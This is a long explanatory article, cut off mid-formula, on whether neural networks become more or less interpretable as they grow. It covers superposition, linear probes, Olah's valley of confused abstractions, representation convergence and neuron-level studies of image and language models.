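# Whether neural networks become more or less interpretable as they grow

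## What "interpretable" and "scale" mean, and where the question came from

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Interpretability research studies a trained network's internals to work out how it produces its outputs. Anyone with a copy of a model can print every parameter and intermediate result, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, these numbers do not explain the model's behaviour and are little help in predicting how it will respond to a new prompt. The image networks that researchers first studied neuron by neuron had millions of parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. Researchers disagree about whether this growth makes the internals easier or harder to understand, partly because they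 mean different things by "understand" and "growth".

### Inside a model that completes a sentence

Take a language model that receives the text "The capital of France is" and continues it with "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, one token per word). It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. The running total at each token is the residual stream. If r is the vector at one token as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

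r′ = r + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token, "is", into a probability for every possible next token, and "Paris" gets the highest probability.

The numbers the model computes as it runs are its activations, and even a short sentence produces many of them. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a tool for viewing and editing the residual stream and demonstrates it on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Five tokens therefore produce about 435,000 residual-stream activations, not counting those inside the layers.

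A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP and produces one number per token. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, and some come close. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists "French neurons" and neurons for Base64, a way of writing data as text. A neuron that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make a computation hard to follow. If a neuron with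 five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them could stand for any of 25 relationships.

For this reason many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about France". Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in activation space, or weighted combinations of neurons. On this view, the activation at the token "France" is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, scaled by how strongly that feature is present. The definition of a feature is still loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* without committing to any, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) still described the notion as fuzzy in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

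Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Each feature then activates some others faintly, and the network can tolerate the noise because most features are absent from most texts. Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic, but *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* rightly warns against treating the two as one idea. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one along each diagonal. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. Yet there is no superposition, because two directions at right angles fit into two dimensions, and a researcher who rotates the axes gets both features back exactly. With three features in the same two neurons, no rotation separates them. The poor reputation of neurons is itself now in dispute. Arora,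 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders provide. (Sparse autoencoders are the learned dictionaries that many researchers took up because neurons seemed unusable.)

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for France, a researcher collects activations from texts that mention France and texts that do not, then fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. The researcher has to choose the concept beforehand, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Zahedi and colleagues found the same limitation in a related tool that translates activations into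 words. They asked Gemma questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and could read the state from the activations at both the city's token and the final token. Swapping the state at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use it at the final token.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traces one for the France sentence in GPT-2 small, numbering the model's 12 layers from zero. Two attention heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the country's name and copy it to the final token. "France" becomes noticeable there at layer 9, and "Paris" overtakes it at layer 10. One of the two heads converts some countries into capitals by itself, and a late MLP adds a component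 that points towards the answer. Lv and colleagues found the heads with a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the same sentence with other countries, pasted a component's activations from those runs into the original run, and measured how far the score for "Paris" fell. Zahedi and colleagues made a more targeted edit in Gemma, replacing the part of the activation that reads as one country with the equivalent for another. For 73% of country pairs, the model then answered with the new country's capital. Random edits of the same size never had that effect.

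### Four meanings of "more interpretable"

Suppose a developer trains a larger successor to this model, and someone reports that it is more interpretable. This could mean that a known concept is easier to read out, so that a probe for "mentions France" makes fewer mistakes than before. That improvement only requires this one concept to be more accessible in the activations, and the rest of the model may be as hard to understand as ever.

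It could also mean that the texts that most strongly activate a randomly chosen neuron or learned dictionary entry more often share a single theme. This definition covers the quality of a typical neuron or entry, but not how many there are to examine.

"More interpretable" can also mean that researchers can account for a larger share of what happens inside a network. When they rebuild its activations from parts they can describe, a smaller fraction of the original is missing from the result.

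In the most demanding sense, a more interpretable network is one whose full explanation is shorter. Chris Olah has pictured interpretability as reverse compilation, which turns a network into code people can read. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel and still be faithful. His colleague Gabriel Goh suggested a test of faithfulness: the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy. How long the description has to be depends on how much the network reuses its parts. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out that if a model used a separate circuit for every task, a complete collection of circuits would leave researchers no better off than the full model does. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, working out which person in a sentence receives something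 and recalling an object's colour from a list. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most, the two circuits shared 25, or 78%. This is encouraging, but both tasks come down to picking an item from the preceding text, so their circuits were more likely to overlap than those of less similar tasks.

As a model grows, it can easily become more interpretable in one of these senses and less in another. A larger model might have a sharper direction for France, which would make a probe for France work better. But it might also gain separate features for French cheeses, French tax law and the suburbs of Lyon, which would make a full explanation of the model longer.

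Shares and absolute amounts can also move in opposite directions. The figures below are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Features in use | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Features researchers can describe | 600 | 90,000 |
| Share described | 60% | 90% |
| Features left undescribed | 400 | 10,000 |

Researchers can describe a much larger share of the large model's features, but it also has 25 times as many features they can't describe. Which figure matters depends on the job. A researcher who wants to know what one randomly chosen feature does is better off with the large model, where the chance of finding a description is 90%. An auditor who wants to rule out that anything in the model does something harmful faces 10,000 undescribed features in the large model, compared with 400 in the small one. The share can also fall while the number of described features rises. If the large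 model had a million features and researchers could describe 300,000 of them, the share would be half that of the small model, but the number described would be 500 times as large.

In practice, researchers usually weight the share by activity instead of counting each feature equally. A feature that appears in one text out of a million adds almost nothing to the total, so the percentage can be high even when a very large number of rare features remain undescribed.

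### Parameters, data and capability

"Scale" is just as loose. It usually means the number of parameters, but people also use it for the amount of training data and for what a model can do. Developers normally increase parameters and data together, so a difference between a small released model and a large one may come from either. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) note in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, that theories of scaling tend to let one of the two grow while holding the other fixed or treating it as unlimited. Theory is weakest when both grow at once, which is the case that matters most for forecasting. To isolate the effect of size, researchers can train several models on the same data and change only their width or depth. This is affordable for small models but expensive for large ones.

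Capability can change without either of the others changing. A network that plays Go better than any human can be much smaller than a chatbot, and better training methods let a new language model match an older one several times its size. The distinction matters because the best-known hypothesis about interpretability and scale was about capability.

### Olah's curve and the valley of confused abstractions

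That hypothesis reached a wide audience through Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. At the time, Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger stressed that the post was his own reading of Olah's views, and Olah replied in the comments that it was a pretty accurate description.

The post contains a graph of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, start high because a person can read their coefficients directly. Interpretability then drops in a region labeled the valley of confused abstractions. Olah's explanation was that models of middling strength lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled substitutes that only roughly track them. Stronger models can express the proper concepts, so interpretability rises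 again as their abstractions become "crisp", peaking at around human-level performance. Beyond that point, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making models harder to interpret. Hubinger suspected that this last decline depends on having an unaided human as the reader, and that people working with AI assistance might avoid it.

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, the superhuman Go program, would sit on the graph. Olah would only speculate, but he hoped people could still understand its abstractions with enough effort. He said that abstractions on the downward slope are extremely useful to anyone who can internalise them, but take more and more work to understand.

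The evidence for the climb out of the valley came from image classifiers. Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than the older AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate but has only around a tenth as many parameters, so the comparison supports a link between interpretability and capability and, if anything, counts against a link with size. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, found the evidence weak even for capability. He noted that the classifiers appeared to use human-like concepts, but nobody had shown how the networks built them, and a wide enough search for images that excite a given neuron turns up bizarre pictures that look like nothing recognizable. Filan also pointed out that a system may use concepts that are easy to understand but hard to recover from its internals, and the graph doesn't show this distinction. People understand each other's concepts, for example,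 but neuroscientists still struggle to find those concepts in the wiring of the brain.

A sharper challenge came from language models. A later forum post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, reproduces an exchange with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works on such models. Nanda doubted that the valley exists for language, because one-layer transformers turned out to be easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. The post's author replied that this might still fit the curve if one-layer transformers sit on the first peak and today's large models have not left the valley yet. The reply is consistent, but if every hard-to-interpret model counts as "still in the valley", only a far stronger model could count against the curve.

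Olah joined the discussion and asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, based on informal observations. A model that recognises handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, but adding one hidden layer makes it very hard. Larger convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably better, and InceptionV1 is better still. Olah offered several possible causes besides confused abstractions. The data may matter more than the models, since overfitting seems to make features less interpretable, and classifiers trained on ImageNet, a harder collection of images, may overfit less. Later image models may also have less superposition. Or the pattern may be specific to vision, or to the particular models he studied. For language models, he thought superposition was the main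 cause, because their features tend to be much sparser than those of image models.

Another commenter suggested that the vertical axis show the total amount of capability people can explain, rather than the fraction. Researchers can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. With this change, the valley and the second peak might reappear for language models even while the explained fraction kept shrinking.

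By 2024 there was still little systematic evidence to settle any of this. Anwar and colleagues observed that most research on scaling measures benchmark performance, and far less of it examines how a model's internal representations change. They posed three questions. The first was whether larger models increasingly learn the same representations as each other, which would let an explanation of one model carry over to the next. The second was whether representations become more or less like those of humans, the issue behind Olah's crisp and alien abstractions. The third was whether representations become more or less linear with size. Many interpretability methods, including linear probes, assume that features are directions, so if representations became less linear as models grew, tools that work on small models could fail on large ones.

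## Why size should change how concepts are stored

Superposition is the most developed theoretical reason to expect size to affect interpretability. A wider network has more dimensions for storing features, but larger models also learn more features. Whether features overlap more or less as models grow depends on which number increases faster.

### When a network overlaps its features

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

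h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a set of adjustable offsets. Training reduces the squared error in x′, weighting each feature's error by its importance Iᵢ. This importance represents how much the feature would help a real network with its task.

If the ReLU is left out, the error behaves roughly like

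Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second grows when their directions overlap, because one feature's presence then distorts the estimate of another. In this linear version, overlap never helps, so the network gives the m most important features directions at right angles and ignores the rest. Adding a ReLU makes overlap less harmful, because a negative offset can push small false signals below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Overlap then causes most of its error when several features occur together, which is rare if features are sparse.

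With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. A small change in how often features were absent or how important they were could abruptly move a feature from unlearned to overlapping with others, or from overlapping to having its own dimension.

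Elhage and colleagues also varied the network's width. When all features were equally important and equally sparse, and far outnumbered the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. The wider network was exactly as crowded as the narrow one, because it used the extra dimensions to represent features the narrow one had left out.

### How much noise the overlap adds

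A rough calculation shows how crowding affects the measurement of a feature. Suppose a layer has d dimensions and each feature has a random direction of length 1. To measure one feature, a researcher takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If the feature has strength 1, it contributes 1 to the result, and every other active feature contributes its overlap with that direction.

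The squared components of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so on average each is 1/d. The overlap between two random directions therefore averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√d. Overlaps with random signs partly cancel, so k active features add noise of about √k × 1/√d = √(k/d).

| Width d | Noise with 50 active features | Active features that would keep noise at 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
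| 768 | 0.26 | 50 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 267 |
| 12,288 | 0.06 | 800 |

The smallest width is GPT-2 small's and the largest is GPT-3's. If 50 features are active in both, the noise is three quarters lower in GPT-3. If the number of active features k grows in proportion to the width d, k/d is constant and the noise stays the same. If k grows with the square root of d, the widest model has 200 active features and a noise level of 0.13, half that of the narrowest.

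The formula depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the model stores. The stored total does matter to a researcher who checks every feature, because some absent features will look present by chance. Among N absent features, the largest false signal is about √(2 ln N) times the typical noise. At a width of 4,096 with 50 active features, the largest false signal is 0.58 for a million stored features and 0.71 for a billion, so storing a thousand times as many features raises it by only about 22%.

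Training can arrange feature directions better than chance would. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together had directions at right angles to each other where possible, which removes the most damaging overlaps. When the network lacked room for both features in a correlated pair, it could merge them and store only their sum. Such a merged feature resembles the muddled substitutes that Olah expected in models of middling strength. A wider network could store the two features separately.

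### More room or more knowledge

The argument for less overlap in larger models is that a sentence about a train journey contains only so many concepts, whichever model processes it. If k, the number of features active at once, depends mainly on the sentence, it should rise slowly with model size, and every feature should become easier to read.

The opposing argument is that a larger model detects more features in the same sentence, such as the period it describes or the writer's likely nationality. In the toy model, each feature keeps its sparsity, so a network with twice as many features has twice as many active at once, and the noise stays the same. Larger models may also learn rarer features, which the toy model packs more tightly.

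Measuring k directly would settle the question, but that requires a complete list of a model's features, which researchers don't have. The estimate also covers only problems caused by overlap, and some researchers argued in 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for messy neurons.

### Overlap as an explanation of scaling laws

The most specific evidence for the "more room" side comes from work on why larger models perform better. A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as a power of its size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that much of this improvement comes from reduced overlap.

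They used a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others, and varied the width m while holding the number of features fixed. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's parameters. With little superposition, the loss came from the features the network ignored, so how it changed with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss fell as about 1/m across a wide range of frequency patterns. This is because when an m-dimensional space holds many more than m unit vectors, their typical overlap is at least about 1/√m, which becomes about 1/m when the error is squared.

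The same geometry limits how many directions can keep their overlaps this small. Liu and colleagues estimate the limit at roughly m²/2 for a model of width m, and their toy networks came close to it. That is about 295,000 directions at a width of 768 and about 75 million at 12,288, so 16 times the width gives 256 times the capacity. A larger model could have less overlap between any two features and also many more features per dimension. Individual concepts would then be easier to read, but a full description of the model would be much longer.

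Liu and colleagues tested the idea on four families of real models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation into next-token scores. The mean squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as 1/m. The size-dependent part of the loss fell as m to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), close to the predicted −1.

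However, a vocabulary hardly grows as the models in a family get wider, so the test holds the number of features nearly constant and cannot show the "more knowledge" effect. It also provides little evidence about concepts in the middle layers. Another limit is that developers have mostly added depth instead of width beyond about 70 billion parameters, so Liu and colleagues expect losses from processing in the layers to become more important. They also suggest that encouraging superposition could help small models match larger ones. If developers did this, a model could become more capable while its features became more crowded.

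### When a concept becomes a direction

The noise estimate assumes that each feature has the same direction wherever it occurs. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exactly how such directions form during training in a simplified network. The data has two concepts, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives a second shape direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions, α, is 1 if shape has a single direction and lower if its direction depends on colour. The higher α is, the fewer mistakes a shape probe trained on red objects makes on blue ones.

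For a network with L hidden layers and no nonlinearities, the final value in the last hidden layer satisfies

arctanh α = [1/(L+1)] arctanh α_in + [L/(L+1)] arctanh α_out.

Here α_in is the same measure applied to the raw inputs, and α_out is the measure applied to the network's training targets. Each extra layer moves α closer to α_out. If α_in is 0.2 and α_out is 0.8, α is 0.57 with one hidden layer and 0.77 with nine. If the two values are swapped, α is 0.28 with nine hidden layers.

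So depth makes concepts more linear only if the targets are more consistent than the inputs. Labels that people write for a classifier usually meet this condition. The targets in next-token prediction are less consistent, because each is one sample from many possible continuations. Width does not appear in the equation. Networks with ReLUs depend more on the inputs and less on the targets, which may help language models, since text itself has a lot of structure.

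Yang and colleagues trained small image networks and found that α did rise with depth. They also proved that when a layer applies either of two common types of nonlinearity, that step can only preserve or weaken a positive α. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, they removed the nonlinearity from the MLP just before the activations they were reading. This raised α for all 18 concepts tested, such as the difference between English and Spanish words, and improved the average accuracy of probes on new examples by about one percentage point. These results support parts of the theory, but none of them compares a small language model with a large one.

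### Whether large models converge

Anwar and colleagues asked whether models learn increasingly similar representations as they grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do, and that these representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that an ideal reality lies behind what people perceive.

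Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect networks' representations to become more alike as the networks grow. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to compute it. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size, which would stop large networks from using their capacity to develop needlessly complex ones.

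In their main test, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model placed closest to it. They did the same for the captions in the language model, then measured how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

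Part of the trend may come from how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider models score higher on many similarity measures even when there is no relationship to find. Deeper models also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances for a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the best score many times, and counting only similarity above that baseline. After the correction, the correlation between language-model capability and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole pattern of similarities between items, fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models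 increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on the wider geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, a car photo's nearest neighbour may simply be the only other vehicle. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement also stopped rising with language-model strength among recent models. But agreement between models of the same type fell much less in larger collections, and interpretability researchers mostly want to apply findings from one language model to another.

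Other researchers have since disputed both corrections. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects every item. They found that models also converge on this larger structure, though much less on exact distances. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculated that about 88% of the links the models shared were between nearest neighbours, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They attributed at least part of the drop in Koepke and colleagues' results to a larger collection requiring a finer comparison. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can erase a real trend, because the baseline for the best-matching layers rises with model size. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a size trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues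 compared fixed layers, the trend stayed positive. They consider global convergence an open question.

The similarity may also not reflect anything the models use. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation, and a stronger version of the hypothesis would need to examine the role representations play in a task. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) examined that role in 16 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using 800 reasoning problems. It split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The models' activations were similar before that point (average CKA of 0.875) and much less similar after it (0.274).

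Usama and Chang did not apply Gröger and colleagues' correction, so the 0.875 is probably too high. Untrained networks scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from architecture. The drop between the two stages is harder to dismiss, because it involves the same models and problems. Usama and Chang also found that a probe trained to predict correctness on one model was right 66% of the time on others, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. An explanation of how one model processes a question may therefore apply to another model better than an explanation of how it reaches its answer.

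## Single neurons in small and large models

The most direct way to interpret a network is to examine its neurons one at a time. A researcher picks a neuron, collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and checks whether they share a theme. Theory does not clearly predict how the results change as networks grow, so researchers have had to measure the effect, first in image models and then in language models.

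### Image models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people who knew nothing about the networks could interpret single units in nine image classifiers. The classifiers ranged from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk studied one unit at a time. They saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely activated it, then picked which of two new images activated it more. A unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

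When the examples were real photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 60% of trials. Their scores hardly differed between models, and where they did, the newer models came out worse, with ConvNeXt and a vision transformer both below GoogLeNet. It made no practical difference whether a model was trained on 400 million images or about a million, or how accurate it was on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 85%. When the examples were synthetic images, generated to excite the unit as much as possible, scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

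The 80% score overstates how interpretable all nine models are. The two images in the middle were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection, and scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme pairs. The test is also lenient towards polysemantic units, since a unit that responded to both cat faces and car fronts could easily pass if both appeared among its nine examples. And the nine models cover only a 13-fold range of sizes, with GoogLeNet the smallest, so the experiment could not test Olah's impression that GoogLeNet was an improvement on AlexNet.

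In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, who wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, describes retraining versions of InceptionV1 that differ 300-fold in size and finding them broadly legible at every size. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for specific cars. Olah had expected weaker models to rely on muddled concepts, but the concepts in these smaller networks were coherent, though coarse.

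When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and the weak tools of the time, which made the result look worse than it was. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but made ordinary improvements to its design, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Even in the original design, the least interpretable neurons were found to spread into neighbouring concepts during training.

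The essay also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence. *Zoom In* showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata has since re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

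The two studies agree more about the effect of size than their titles suggest. Zimmermann and colleagues found no gain with size, and Cammarata found legible neurons at every size, so in neither study did a typical neuron become easier to read because the network was bigger. The studies disagree about how readable neurons are and whether modern designs helped. Some of that disagreement may come from sampling, because Zimmermann and colleagues chose a layer at random before choosing a unit, so a large improvement in the last layers would have changed their averages only a little. The rest may come from the judges. Zimmermann and colleagues had strangers with no stake in the outcome answer a question with a right answer, while Cammarata relied on personal inspection and calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata also works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and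 benefits if networks are readable.

### Language models in 2023

Large language models have too many neurons for people to inspect. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. An explainer model reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation, such as "mentions of France". A simulator model then predicts the activation at each token from only the explanation and the text. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

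In an invented example, a neuron's activations on "The capital of France is" are 0, 0, 0, 9 and 1. A simulator given the explanation "mentions of France" might guess 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the neuron's activations. Given "nouns", it might guess 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0, and the correlation drops to 0.58. A vague explanation therefore scores lower, even though the neuron does fire on a noun.

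Most neurons scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, said that about 1.7% were interpretable by its most generous measure. Scores also fell as the subject models grew, and Bills and colleagues suspected that this was partly because later layers are harder to explain. But a low score can result from a poor explainer as well as from a neuron that is hard to interpret. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 revised its first attempt against possible counterexamples, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. Training the subject model with a different activation function also raised scores. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on the explainer and the design of the subject model as well as on how legible the neurons are.

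Even the high-scoring explanations were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations for the top 0.6% of neurons, those GPT-4 rated as well explained, by treating each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron would fire. The precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not happen. An explanation can have a high correlation if it gets the few strongest activations right, even if it also covers many texts that don't activate the neuron.

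Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, came from the opposite direction. They began with a list of over 100 properties of text, such as being in French or being Python code, and looked for the neurons that detect each one. Their tool was a sparse probe, a linear probe that may use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron nearly does the job. If it takes dozens, the property is spread out. They scored each probe by combining its precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and its recall R (the share of real cases it detects):

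F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision and recall help identify what a neuron responds to. A neuron with low precision and high recall for French probably responds to other things as well, or to something broader, such as all Romance languages. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

They ran the probes on seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven learned from the same text, so differences between them come mostly from size. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons for a given property, which supports the view that size helps. But individual properties varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. For others, one neuron's role split among several narrower ones, much as happened with Cammarata's car neuron. Many stayed the same or changed with no visible pattern.

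Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons differed between layers. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broad properties like Python code, although the researchers stressed that nobody could yet prove a neuron monosemantic. In the first quarter of the layers, many neurons responded to large numbers of unrelated phrases, and the model recognised an expression such as "social security" from a combination of these neurons.

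*Neurons in Large Language Models* reports that more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of a 66-billion-parameter model never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the remaining neurons detected particular tokens or short sequences. Both these dead neurons and the token detectors became more common as models grew. Token detectors are about as easy to interpret as neurons can be. The dead neurons are harder to reconcile with superposition, since a layer that leaves most of its neurons unused does not appear to be short of neurons.

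The sparse probes could find only the properties that Gurnee and colleagues thought to look for. They can show that a larger model has a neuron that responds more selectively to French, but they provide no information about the thousands of neurons that matched none of these properties.

### Neurons that recur from one model to another

A more recent method needs no list of concepts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that independently trained models have in common, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They ran two models on the same text, about 10 million tokens, correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, and kept only the pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match. The reasoning is that two models are unlikely to learn the same arbitrary mixture of concepts, so a neuron that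 appears in both probably tracks something real in the text.

Dravid and colleagues compared models of similar size from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), starting at about 100 million parameters and ending at 30 billion. The number of shared neurons R followed a power law in the total number of neurons x:

R = c xᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

The total number of neurons grew about 50-fold over this range, from 40,000 to 2 million. With these exponents, the number of shared neurons grows 7- to 15-fold, so their fraction of the total falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was. Image models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters gave the same range of exponents. Untrained networks had very few matches and no trend, so the growth is not just a result of larger models having more chances to match by luck.

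As networks grew, the shared neurons also became more selective and shifted towards specialised areas such as code and mathematics, while the other neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each one reduces the network's loss, and assume that importance falls with rank r as r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The most important features each get their own neuron. Less important features share neurons, and each network combines them differently, so these neurons do not match across networks. A larger network can isolate more features, but the total number of features it stores grows faster.

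Dravid and colleagues filtered training data using shared neurons that respond to one area of programming. The neurons' selection was nearly as accurate as the true labels, and a model trained further on the filtered data performed as well as one trained on correctly labelled data.

Whether neurons become more readable with size therefore depends on how a researcher picks them. A researcher who searches for highly selective neurons will find more of them, and cleaner ones, in a large model than in a small one, but one who picks neurons at random is increasingly likely to get one from the less selective majority as models grow.

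### The 2026 case for neurons

Opinion has shifted most about the majority of neurons. Some researchers still assume that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, are everywhere. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this assumption and presents a system of AI agents that aims to explain such neurons. Cammarata claims in an essay that this view is badly out of date.

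The claim concerns neurons with two signs. In many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·r) × (u·r).

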